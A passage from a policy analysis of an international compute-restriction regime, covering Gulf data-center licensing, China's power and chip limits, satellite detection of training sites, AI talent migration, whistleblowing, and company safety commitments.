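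Even if the rule survives, its effect will depend on how BIS applies it. BIS expects about a hundred more license applications a year and will judge each one individually, but it has published no criteria. Operators that miss the February deadline face "future export restrictions", which would stop them from getting more chips but let them keep the ones they have. The Tech Portal reports that Chinese companies tried to secure overseas capacity before the rule came out. BIS already has trouble enforcing the controls on physical chips, according to US government auditors cited by Tan.

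### The Gulf states

The largest known Gulf project is a 1-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster described in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The Emirati company G42 agreed in 2025 to build this data center for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain has announced plans for about 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. These are construction plans, so an assessor should not count them as installed chips.

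A Blackwell chip takes roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. One gigawatt could therefore run about 500,000 of them, or 1.25 million H100-equivalents. Less than a quarter of these could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. The full 5 gigawatts would run about 6.2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the best estimate of all the computing power available to Chinese users in November 2026.

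Licensed purchases have been much smaller than that. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. That is almost 90,000 H100-equivalents per company, enough for about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days if one training run used all of them.

American policy toward the UAE has become more generous since then. A rule of July 10, 2026, moved the country into the group with the most favorable export treatment. Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* explains that only organizations on an approved list can receive advanced computing hardware without a license, although Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes that press reports described the hardware as license-free for the UAE. The list includes several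 American AI companies and their subsidiaries, and others can apply to join it.

Some approved entities will lose their place on the list if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 10, 2027", according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). This condition would give the United States authority over the company running the chips as well as the chips, though the UAE would still physically control the site.

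US officials have worried mainly about the Gulf's ties to China. G42 used Huawei equipment until it agreed to remove Chinese hardware ahead of a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. BIS justified the UAE's new status partly by citing the country's commitment to prevent the diversion of American technology. Companies on the approved list must still follow the November rule, so even if they can import chips without a license, they can't rent Chinese firms more computing power at one site than 760 H100s provide. The UAE and Qatar joined Pax Silica in January 2026, but membership puts no binding limits on their chips.

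The 2026 war with Iran has made the construction plans less certain. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, through which the Gulf exports much of its oil and gas, probably wouldn't derail worldwide growth in AI computing, but that it could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

### A ranking that appears to count planned sites

TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the UAE second in the world, with 23.1 million H100-equivalents. That would be more than all the AI chips that the leading designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, about 20 million. The ranking's own chip counts make the problem clear:

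| Country | H100-equivalents in the ranking | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 23.1 million | 188,000 | 123 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 54,000 | 133 |
| France | 2.4 million | 989,000 | 2.4 |
| China | 400,000 | 629,000 | 0.6 |

No chip on sale is 123 times as fast as an H100. The French figure is plausible for Blackwell chips, and the Chinese figure is plausible for older or weaker chips, but the two Gulf figures can't match the chips listed beside them.

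TRG probably included planned sites. It took its main data from Epoch AI's list of clusters, which includes both planned and existing sites. The owner of a planned site can announce its power capacity long before saying how many chips it will contain, and the site's computing power can be estimated from that capacity. TRG's ranking also lists 6.4 gigawatts of power capacity for the UAE, most of which could be the planned Abu Dhabi cluster. TRG doesn't say that it included planned sites, but the total can't represent working chips.

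If the 188,000 chips exist and are all Blackwells, the UAE has about 470,000 H100-equivalents, a fiftieth of the figure in the ranking. A coalition that relied on the ranking could wrongly conclude that the UAE is by far the most important outsider to recruit, because the ranking gives it 58 times as much computing power as China.

### Whether host countries have to join

License terms can keep Chinese customers out and also limit what operators do with the chips. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales (Federal Register, 2026) requires Chinese buyers to screen remote users. A license could also forbid training runs above the coalition's cap and require the operator to admit inspectors. The November rule treats some changes in how a data center uses its chips as new transfers, so American officials already have a model for enforcing such terms after delivery.

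This might work better than refusing to rent to Chinese companies. Tan notes that cloud providers can technically monitor what their customers run, though they generally say they don't, and that rentals may help American intelligence agencies follow China's progress. A laboratory that rents chips under such a license has to stay below the cap, while one using Huawei chips in China doesn't. Cutting off rentals could also provoke China to restrict rare earths, as it did in 2025 after Washington extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. But China could use rented chips for research and for many runs below the cap, so a regime that limits research would still have reason to refuse rentals.

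The main penalty for breaking a license is losing access to future chips. That is a serious threat to a country that wants a growing cloud industry, especially while Chinese chipmakers have few chips to export, but less so to one that already has enough chips for a forbidden run. If the UAE took over a gigawatt site, the coalition could refuse repairs and new chips, but the installed chips would probably work long enough to finish the run.

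Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a host therefore has to join once it has about 290,000 H100-equivalents that it could use together. At 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, that is a site of roughly 230 megawatts. The UAE will reach that size if it completes a quarter of its first gigawatt, and Malaysia may reach it too. These countries wouldn't have to adopt all of the supplier coalition's export controls, but they would have to accept the cap and allow inspections of their largest sites. License terms should be enough for countries with much smaller clusters, as long as the United States keeps enforcing them. The United States has not been consistent so far. It moved the UAE from a capped group to its most favored one in 18 months.

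Under a halt at 10²⁴ FLOP, almost any country with a commercial AI data center would have to be a member.

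## Electricity and construction as limits on computing power

AI chips need electricity and a building to run in, and China is good at providing both. Some people think this makes up for its weaker chips. AI Central's *The Engine of China's AI Leadership* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at a conference in Paris that "in China, they have plenty of energy, they'll just use more chips". In the investment commentary *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan expects energy to decide the whole contest. If that is right, a coalition that controls only the chip supply covers less than it appears to.

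### Power per H100-equivalent

Either electricity or chips can limit a country's computing power, depending on which runs out first:

$$\text{H100-equivalents running} = \min\left(\frac{\text{power available}}{\text{power per H100-equivalent}},\ \text{H100-equivalents available}\right)$$

Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia runs about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts xAI's Memphis site at 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts. The Chinese company VNET runs a site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, that is larger than Horinger, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). The figures below are for IT power, which runs servers and network equipment but not cooling.

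| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts for each | Projected size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 | 141,000 on 351 MW in early 2028 |
| VNET Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.8 | 388,000 on 700 MW in late 2027 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 | 1,824,000 on 1,531 MW in early 2027 |

Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimated the computing power using assumptions about chip efficiency, so this ratio isn't a direct measurement. But the research firm SemiAnalysis also puts the efficiency gap at about 2.5 times, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

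China can easily afford the extra electricity. Power in Inner Mongolia costs about 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Edison, in *China Is Building a Massive AI Data Center to Rival America’s Stargate*. At that price, a year of power for one H100-equivalent costs about $1,000 at Horinger, and would cost about $400 at Colossus 2's efficiency. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent to build and equip. If a local government paid half the power bill, the operator would save about $500 a year per H100-equivalent. This subsidy could make Huawei's chips slightly more attractive, but it would not increase their supply.

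The efficiency gap may widen. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's next building implies about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, because each of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips does half as much arithmetic as an H100 and uses about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the power for other equipment. The 950DT moves data faster than an H100, so the extra power it needs is much smaller for running models than for training them.

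### Data centers waiting for chips

Chinese companies already have more data center space and power than they can use. Epoch AI cites a server rack occupancy rate of about 76% for the district around Horinger. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a 1-gigawatt data center for domestic chips but has switched on only part of it. Neither case proves a chip shortage, since new data centers usually fill up in stages.

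DeepSeek's plans show the chip shortage more clearly. TechNode (2026) reports that the company wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a site in Inner Mongolia, and that its schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. The site is eventually supposed to use about a gigawatt, enough for about 560,000 of these chips at 1.8 kilowatts each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 of them in 2026 for all its customers. Huawei has put off a full international launch because it can't meet Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

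The roughly 1.5 million Ascend chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would need only 2.7 gigawatts, even if China used all of them. China generated an average of almost 1,100 gigawatts of electricity in 2023, or about 9,500 terawatt-hours over the year, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). The United States generated 4,300 terawatt-hours. In 2000, China had generated only a third as much as the United States.

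China is also adding generating capacity much faster. Heffernan says it added more than eight times as much as the United States in 2025. The United States added nearly 40 gigawatts of solar power alone in 2024. If it added at least 40 gigawatts from all sources in 2025, China added more than 320. Wind and solar plants produce well below their rated output most of the time, but even a fifth of 320 gigawatts is an average output of 64 gigawatts.

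An optimistic estimate of Huawei's output for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which would need 25 to 38 gigawatts at Horinger's present efficiency. Electricity is therefore unlikely to limit China's computing power before 2030, though transmission lines could limit particular sites. Electricity could become a limit sooner if China gained access to very large numbers of foreign chips.

The spare capacity makes a lapse in chip controls more dangerous. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for networking, cooling and other equipment. An H200 is rated at 700 watts, so the 600,000 stored in Hong Kong would need about a gigawatt. China could probably find that much within months by using partly empty sites. A coalition would therefore have little time to reverse a mistaken sale before the chips were in use.

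### Speed and cost of construction

China builds data centers cheaply, but its best-known sites haven't been built faster than the best American ones. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab with a planned capacity of 800 megawatts. Its builder, the wind-turbine maker Envision, delivered the first 120 megawatts within a year at a fifth of American costs. The surrounding industrial zone had nearly 30,000 construction workers at 22 data center projects.

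Envision also supplies much of the power. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that two wind farms totaling 420 megawatts will serve the first two phases, which need 240 megawatts. The turbines average 35–40% of their rated output, or about 147 to 168 megawatts. This fits Envision's target of supplying more than 60% of the campus's electricity. Batteries cover up to four hours of weak wind, but the campus still needs the grid or another steady source.

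xAI cleared the land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, beside an existing building. It had about 278,000 H100-equivalents running there by October and 1.1 million by the following June. Huawei needed 20 months to bring Horinger's first building into operation and 34 to reach 81,000. Huawei may have had little reason to hurry if it was short of chips, so this comparison doesn't show how fast China could build in an emergency.

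Cheap construction also saves relatively little, because IT equipment, mainly chips, accounts for about 80% of a data center's capital cost, according to a Bank of America estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Cutting all other capital costs by 80% would reduce the total by only 16%. American companies also have much more to spend. Goldman Sachs expected the five largest to invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for four large Chinese companies, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026).

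### The American power shortage

The United States has trouble supplying enough electricity for its chips. Nvidia's 2026 output, about 23 million H100-equivalents, would need almost 20 gigawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency. If the American share stays near 72%, the country would need about 14 gigawatts for one year's chips, not counting cooling. It added only about 50 gigawatts of steady generating capacity between 2000 and 2023, according to an estimate in the Carnegie paper.

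New power plants took an average of five years to connect to the American grid in 2023, up from less than two years in 2000–2007. Texas connects projects in two to three years because it lets them start before all the transmission upgrades are complete, then limits their output when lines are overloaded. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. Many developers avoid the grid by installing gas turbines on site, but GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028.

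Colossus 2 gets its power from its own generators, which have a capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, which Epoch AI thinks may have been a way to get faster approval. Building private generators is harder now that turbines are becoming scarce and local opposition is growing. Tan and colleagues report that hostility to data centers in Texas is at its highest ever, while Inner Mongolia has seen no such backlash. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new construction.

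Morgan Stanley expects American data centers to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028, according to Heffernan. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 49 gigawatts could run more than 50 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as chip companies had sold worldwide by September 2026. The actual shortage may be smaller. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that two-thirds of data centers' requests for power disappear when developers have to pay for them. They also cite an International Energy Agency finding that the American and European grids could take another 110 gigawatts of data centers if those data centers cut their demand 1% of the time.

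Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, already calls power a bigger problem than any surplus of chips. For the United States as a whole, power will probably become the main limit in 2027 or 2028, when Nvidia's output is due to be several times larger and turbines are still scarce. More flexible grid rules could delay this. The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a project on Europe's future in AI, instead treats chipmaking as the main limit. It projects 370 gigawatts of AI data centers worldwide by 2031, with a little under 70%, or about 250 gigawatts, in the United States. That is about half of the country's average electricity generation in 2023, so the forecast seems to underestimate the difficulty of supplying power.

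If an American power shortage kept coalition members from switching on their new chips, China's share of world computing power would fall more slowly, though this would not help China break a fixed cap on training runs. Companies with chips in warehouses would also want to send them to countries with available power, and would lobby against export rules that restricted this. A halt on new data centers would eliminate most of the American shortage.

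### The Carnegie proposal for allied data centers

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to spread its AI data centers among democratic allies. They name Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain and India as possible partners, which together with the United States would generate far more electricity than China. The group would be an informal network whose members would speed up approvals for one another's investments, secure minerals together, do joint safety research and follow common rules for reporting incidents.

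The proposal is based on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay costs the owner about $550 million, or 5.5% of the project's lifetime value, more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost. The typical time from approval to first operation is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The model doesn't cover China. Its timelines for countries other than the United States are uncertain, since some depend on only a few projects, and the UAE figure doesn't include the effects of the war with Iran.

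The Carnegie paper argues that democracies should stay ahead of China, and it opposes a moratorium on data centers because that would give up their lead. The coalition it proposes is therefore not an AI restriction regime and would not stop a member from training a larger model. It would also do little to reduce computing power outside the coalition. Europe 2031 points out that chip factories are already working close to capacity, so a data center in France mostly takes chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

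The proposal would change how many governments have to accept a restriction. Like the Gulf states, an ally would have to join a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP once it had a large enough site, roughly 250 megawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency. Few allies are close to that now. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana.

By 2031 the list could be much longer. Europe 2031 counts announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada, Brazil, France and Portugal. It also forecasts sites of more than 500 megawatts in the Netherlands, Romania, Norway, Germany, Italy and Britain. South Korea and the Netherlands are already in the supplier coalition, but the other twelve countries would have to join if they completed these sites. Some of the projects will fail, but more efficient chips will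 lower the power a host needs to reach the threshold.

The authors suggest giving allies preferential access to chips, which the coalition could make conditional on accepting the cap and inspections. This would be much easier to do before the data centers open than afterwards. American negotiators would then have to persuade a dozen more governments, but most would be allies that want American chips.

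### Finding hidden sites by their power use

Large data centers are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power a site can use. At Horinger, the blur of moving fans, water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside showed analysts that buildings were operating.

The table shows how much IT power a site would need for a 100-day run, using Colossus 2's efficiency for Nvidia chips and Horinger's for Huawei chips.

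| Training run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | With Nvidia chips | With Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 250 MW | 610 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 25 MW | 61 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 2.5 MW | 6 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.25 MW | 0.6 MW |

The Huawei figures would be almost twice as high if its chips do only 56% as much training work as their specifications suggest. China's inefficient chips therefore make a secret frontier run easier to notice. A gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes, so 610 megawatts would supply a large city. But a Huawei site big enough to violate a halt at 10²⁴ FLOP would use only as much power as about 450 homes, and no satellite survey would distinguish such a site from ordinary factories and offices.

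Power also gives only a rough idea of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity at 286 megawatts based on its cooling equipment, counting a building that was not yet running. Estimates based on the substation and the backup generators were 304 and 230 megawatts. An observer who didn't know which chips were inside would be much further off, because 286 megawatts could run Huawei chips equivalent to about 136,000 H100s or Nvidia chips equivalent to about 336,000.

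China could exceed a cap without a hidden site. If VNET's Ulanqab campus reaches its projected size in late 2027, it could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four and a half months, even after the 56% adjustment. Anyone can buy satellite images of the campus, and VNET says publicly that it handles training work, but Epoch AI lists ByteDance only as a possible user of the chips.

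## Whether a regime can cover researchers

Unlike a data center, researchers can move to jobs in other countries, and no supplier can withhold skills they have already learned. By the newest counts, more authors at the leading AI conference work in China than in the United States. The supplier coalition therefore lacks the kind of control over talent that it has over memory and lithography, though it could still restrict what researchers in its own countries do.

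### Counting conference authors

Most counts of AI talent are based on authors who publish at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which accepts about a quarter of the papers submitted to it. These counts follow MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which traces where leading researchers come from, where they work and what path they took in between. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, did this for the 2019 and 2022 conferences.

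Two successors have applied its method to the 2025 conference. The Economist traced almost 4,000 authors of 600 randomly chosen papers. For Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors. The 2019 figures below, from a sample of 675 authors, appear in Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

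| Conference and count | First degree in China | Work in China | Work in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022, MacroPolo data as Carnegie gives them | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025, The Economist | About half | 37% | 32% |
| 2025, Carnegie | 57% | 41% | 34% |

Chance could explain why the two counts for 2025 differ on where authors work, but probably not the whole gap in first degrees. Co-authors often work in the same country, so The Economist's sample is closer to 600 independent observations than 4,000, with a margin of error of up to about 4 percentage points. The 2022 baseline is also slightly uncertain, because Sheehan and Zhuang put it at 42% for the United States and 28% for China. The shift toward China since 2019 is far larger than either discrepancy.

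In Carnegie's sample, China leads by 44 percentage points when researchers are counted by where they earned their first degree (57% to 13%), but by only 7 when they are counted by where they work. MacroPolo (2019) pointed out that first degree is an imperfect guide to origin, because someone born in China who went to college in the United States counts as American. Workplace matters most for an AI restriction because it determines which government can send an inspector.

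Carnegie also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. The US gain is roughly the difference between the number of people in the sample who work in the United States (about 3,500) and the number who took their first degree there (about 1,340). The figures therefore reflect moves over whole careers, not one year's migration.

Recent migration looks much worse for the United States. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. In the same data, the United States has 220,520 AI authors and inventors, more than four times as many as India, the next country. But the data leave out talent in China, so they can't show whether the United States or China has more, and they may miss many arrivals from China.

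### Laboratory staff and famous names

Conference authors are not the people who build most frontier models. Stanford HAI counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from a university. The Economist warns that Chinese scientists may have more reason to present at NeurIPS, because promotions often depend on it, while leading American researchers increasingly work in laboratories that publish little. Mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contributions from the top 50 institutions at the April 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). That is similar to the NeurIPS result and probably has the same bias.

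Staff lists come closer to identifying the people who matter, but few are public. The Economist's article, which La Nación also published as *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution, though the list includes marketing and design staff. According to a leaked list, half the researchers at Meta's superintelligence laboratory come from China.

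Ranking researchers by citations gives yet another result. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative memo, that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. They say that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and that these countries could "call home" many of them.

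The "or" makes this figure much less impressive. It includes both a Canadian who has worked in California for twenty years and an American at Oxford, so all 87 could in principle live in the United States. The list comes from Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning" in October 2025. It favors people with famous papers, who may never have managed a training run on tens of thousands of chips.

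A frontier model also takes a large team and many chips. The memo puts the combined AI computing power of the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000 H100-equivalents. A fifth of that could do a training run of about 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is far below the frontier. The memo does give one good reason to take talent seriously. Meta had plenty of chips and data but seems to have struggled because it had too few leading researchers.

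### Who stays and who goes home

The United States has kept most of its existing Chinese researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 authors from the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and were then at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. But the ten included two founders, one of them Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, so a few departures can matter a lot.

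DeepSeek's staff seem to show the opposite. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart studied the 356 researchers who wrote the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 had never held a post outside China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

The two results are compatible, because Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States, while Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company. The Hoover figures therefore show that a Chinese laboratory can reach the frontier with mostly home-trained staff, but not that most Chinese researchers leave the United States. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates this when it describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China", since 80 of the 356 had held an American affiliation. However, Johnston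 and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* found that 63% of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

More young researchers now never leave China. Carnegie Endowment finds that 69% of NeurIPS authors with first degrees from Chinese universities work in China, up from 57% in 2022. If the coalition stopped all movement of people tomorrow, China would still have more NeurIPS authors than any other country.

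### Restricting research

Besides the research on training methods and chips that the MIRI draft would restrict, Scher and colleagues want to ban work that would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and listening to whistleblowers.

They describe these limits as narrow, but the boundary would be hard to draw. Research at NeurIPS includes making models more efficient, compressing them and transferring knowledge from one to another. A compression method that lets a hospital run a model on its own computer also lets an outsider run more copies of a dangerous one. A ban also can't withdraw results that are already public, and NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025 alone.

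Interviews would need few staff. If one interviewer can see 200 people a year, about 130 interviewers could see every NeurIPS author annually. But the burden would fall mostly on innocent people. If 1% of honest researchers gave answers that looked suspicious, about 250 would be wrongly suspected each year. Sheehan and Zhuang recall that US prosecutors indicted several Chinese researchers in high-profile cases, many of which collapsed, and that 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said in a 2021 survey that they felt racially profiled by the US government. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse and could leak sensitive information.

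The coalition couldn't interview anyone in China without Beijing's consent. Even if every NeurIPS author outside China worked in a member country, interviews would reach only 59% of all NeurIPS authors.

Whistleblowers are more promising because a large project has many people who could talk. If each of $n$ people independently has a chance $p$ of reporting it, then:

$$\text{chance of at least one report} = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

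If 356 people, as many as signed DeepSeek's papers, each have a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is 97%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it falls to 30%. Legal protection, money and a safe place to live would make each person more likely to report, without restricting anyone's freedom. But the formula assumes that people decide independently, and colleagues who fear the same police don't, so it is too optimistic for a secret state project. A member government could easily protect whistleblowers in its own laboratories, but it could offer those in China little beyond asylum if they got out.

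### Restricting where people work

Governments already use visas more than any other tool, but restricting them can easily backfire. The United States has for years refused visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions linked to China's military, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Ma and Yang think tighter visa rules and better jobs in China are among the reasons more Chinese graduates stay home.

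Around 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a PhD have historically stayed long term. For every hundred it turns away, the United States therefore loses about ninety people its inspectors could have interviewed. Refusing entry keeps some researchers from taking American methods home, but the Hoover figures suggest that China can train its own researchers. The loss to American science would also be large. Non-citizens make up nearly half of AI-relevant PhD graduates in the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), and about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a Chinese first degree.

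*In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large grants.

China also stops some people from leaving. InfoCom describes rules that let Beijing impose exit bans lasting months or years on citizens who break export controls in ways that threaten industrial or technological security. The Business Times' *归国者* (2026) recounts the case of Manus, an AI company founded in China that moved to Singapore in 2025. When Meta sought to buy it, Chinese officials investigated, and reportedly barred its chief executive and chief scientist from leaving the country. The officials objected that Manus had taken 40 key technical staff and related data with it. Such powers could help enforce a restriction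 if China joined it, though they would severely limit people's liberty. If China did not join, the same powers would keep researchers out of the coalition's reach.

A gentler option is a contract that forbids a researcher to join a rival for a year, but it would be hard to enforce against someone who has moved to Shanghai. Paying researchers to stay may work better, especially under a halt, which would leave many frontier researchers with nothing to do just as Chinese firms were recruiting. Paying 10,000 of them $500,000 a year to work on permitted research would cost $5 billion, less than 1% of what the five largest American technology companies were expected to invest in 2026. Ma told The Business Times that rewards work far better than penalties at keeping talent.

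The coalition would lose a great deal of knowledge by cutting off scientific contact with China. Of the 40,000 articles the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, 40% had corresponding authors in China, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The share of papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers is already falling. These collaborations are also one of the few ways members can learn what Chinese laboratories are doing.

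### Researchers without enough chips

A shortage of computing power makes researchers less productive, since most of a laboratory's research compute goes to experiments. If the United States has 72% of the world's roughly 49 million H100-equivalents and Chinese users have 6 million, the United States has about 4,000 per NeurIPS author and China has 570. The comparison is crude because most chips are used for work other than research. Still, the gap may help explain why the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30, although China had more conference authors.

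Researchers can also go to where the chips are. The Business Times reported that MiroMind, an AI company with operations in China and abroad, arranged Japanese and Singaporean work visas for some of its Chinese staff so they could use computing power there. Such arrangements became politically sensitive after the Manus case. Other researchers stay home and look for methods that need fewer chips, which over time lets a fixed stock of chips do more.

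### AI systems that do research

Counting researchers becomes a less reliable measure of a state's or firm's research capacity when AI systems can also do research. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI will automate its own research and development range from 2028 to 2033. Scher and colleagues want their proposed halt to begin before then, because AI systems that can automate this work could improve their successors within months or a few years.

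Suppose a cluster of 16 H100s could run ten copies of a model, each as productive as one researcher. One percent of the computing power available to Chinese users, about 60,000 H100-equivalents, would then do the work of 37,500 researchers, more than the number of authors at NeurIPS 2025. Both numbers in that assumption are guesses, and the copies would also need chips for their experiments. But the example shows why, as automated research improves, an assessor should give less weight to talent and more to chips that can run models.

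Automated AI research would also change which countries have to join. The UAE has only about 3,100 AI authors and inventors, according to Stanford HAI, so a lack of staff might keep it from using its planned data centers to build a frontier model. If it could rent or download an AI system that does the work of a capable researcher, that obstacle would largely disappear.

Whistleblowing would become less reliable too. If each member of a 356-person team had a 1% chance of reporting, replacing all but 31 of them with AI systems would cut the chance of at least one report from 97% to 27%.

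## Signing up firms instead of states

Companies own most of the chips and employ most of the researchers that an AI restriction would cover. Belfield thinks international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because no university or start-up could pay for the largest training runs. A regime could try to sign up those companies directly instead of waiting for their governments to agree.

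### Who would have to sign

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse to start a training run or release a model. Data-center owners can refuse to rent chips for a forbidden run. Chipmakers and toolmakers, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, can refuse to supply a buyer that hasn't signed.

Data-center owners could do much to enforce a restriction because so few of them are large. Epoch AI estimates that five "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave for its compute, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. A few suppliers could therefore stop either developer from doing a large training run.

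The five hyperscalers' share of the world's computing power has risen, but other owners' computing power has grown too. These owners hold 29% of about 20 million H100-equivalents, or about 5.8 million. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, they had about 900,000 in early 2024, so their total grew about sixfold. If they pooled their computing power, they could do 20 runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once. xAI, which is not one of the five, could do one such run in 100 days with about a quarter of Colossus 2.

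Some hyperscalers also own part of the developers they would have to police. Microsoft has about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would lose a large customer and damage its own investment.

### What companies have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The signatories included China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the UAE's G42. Nvidia and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

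The Seoul commitments show that Chinese and American developers can accept the same text. But each company set its own limits, and nobody could punish a company that did nothing. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies that had published safety policies of this kind, and none was Chinese.

Companies can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If two developers with that policy were about equally advanced, neither would have to pause.

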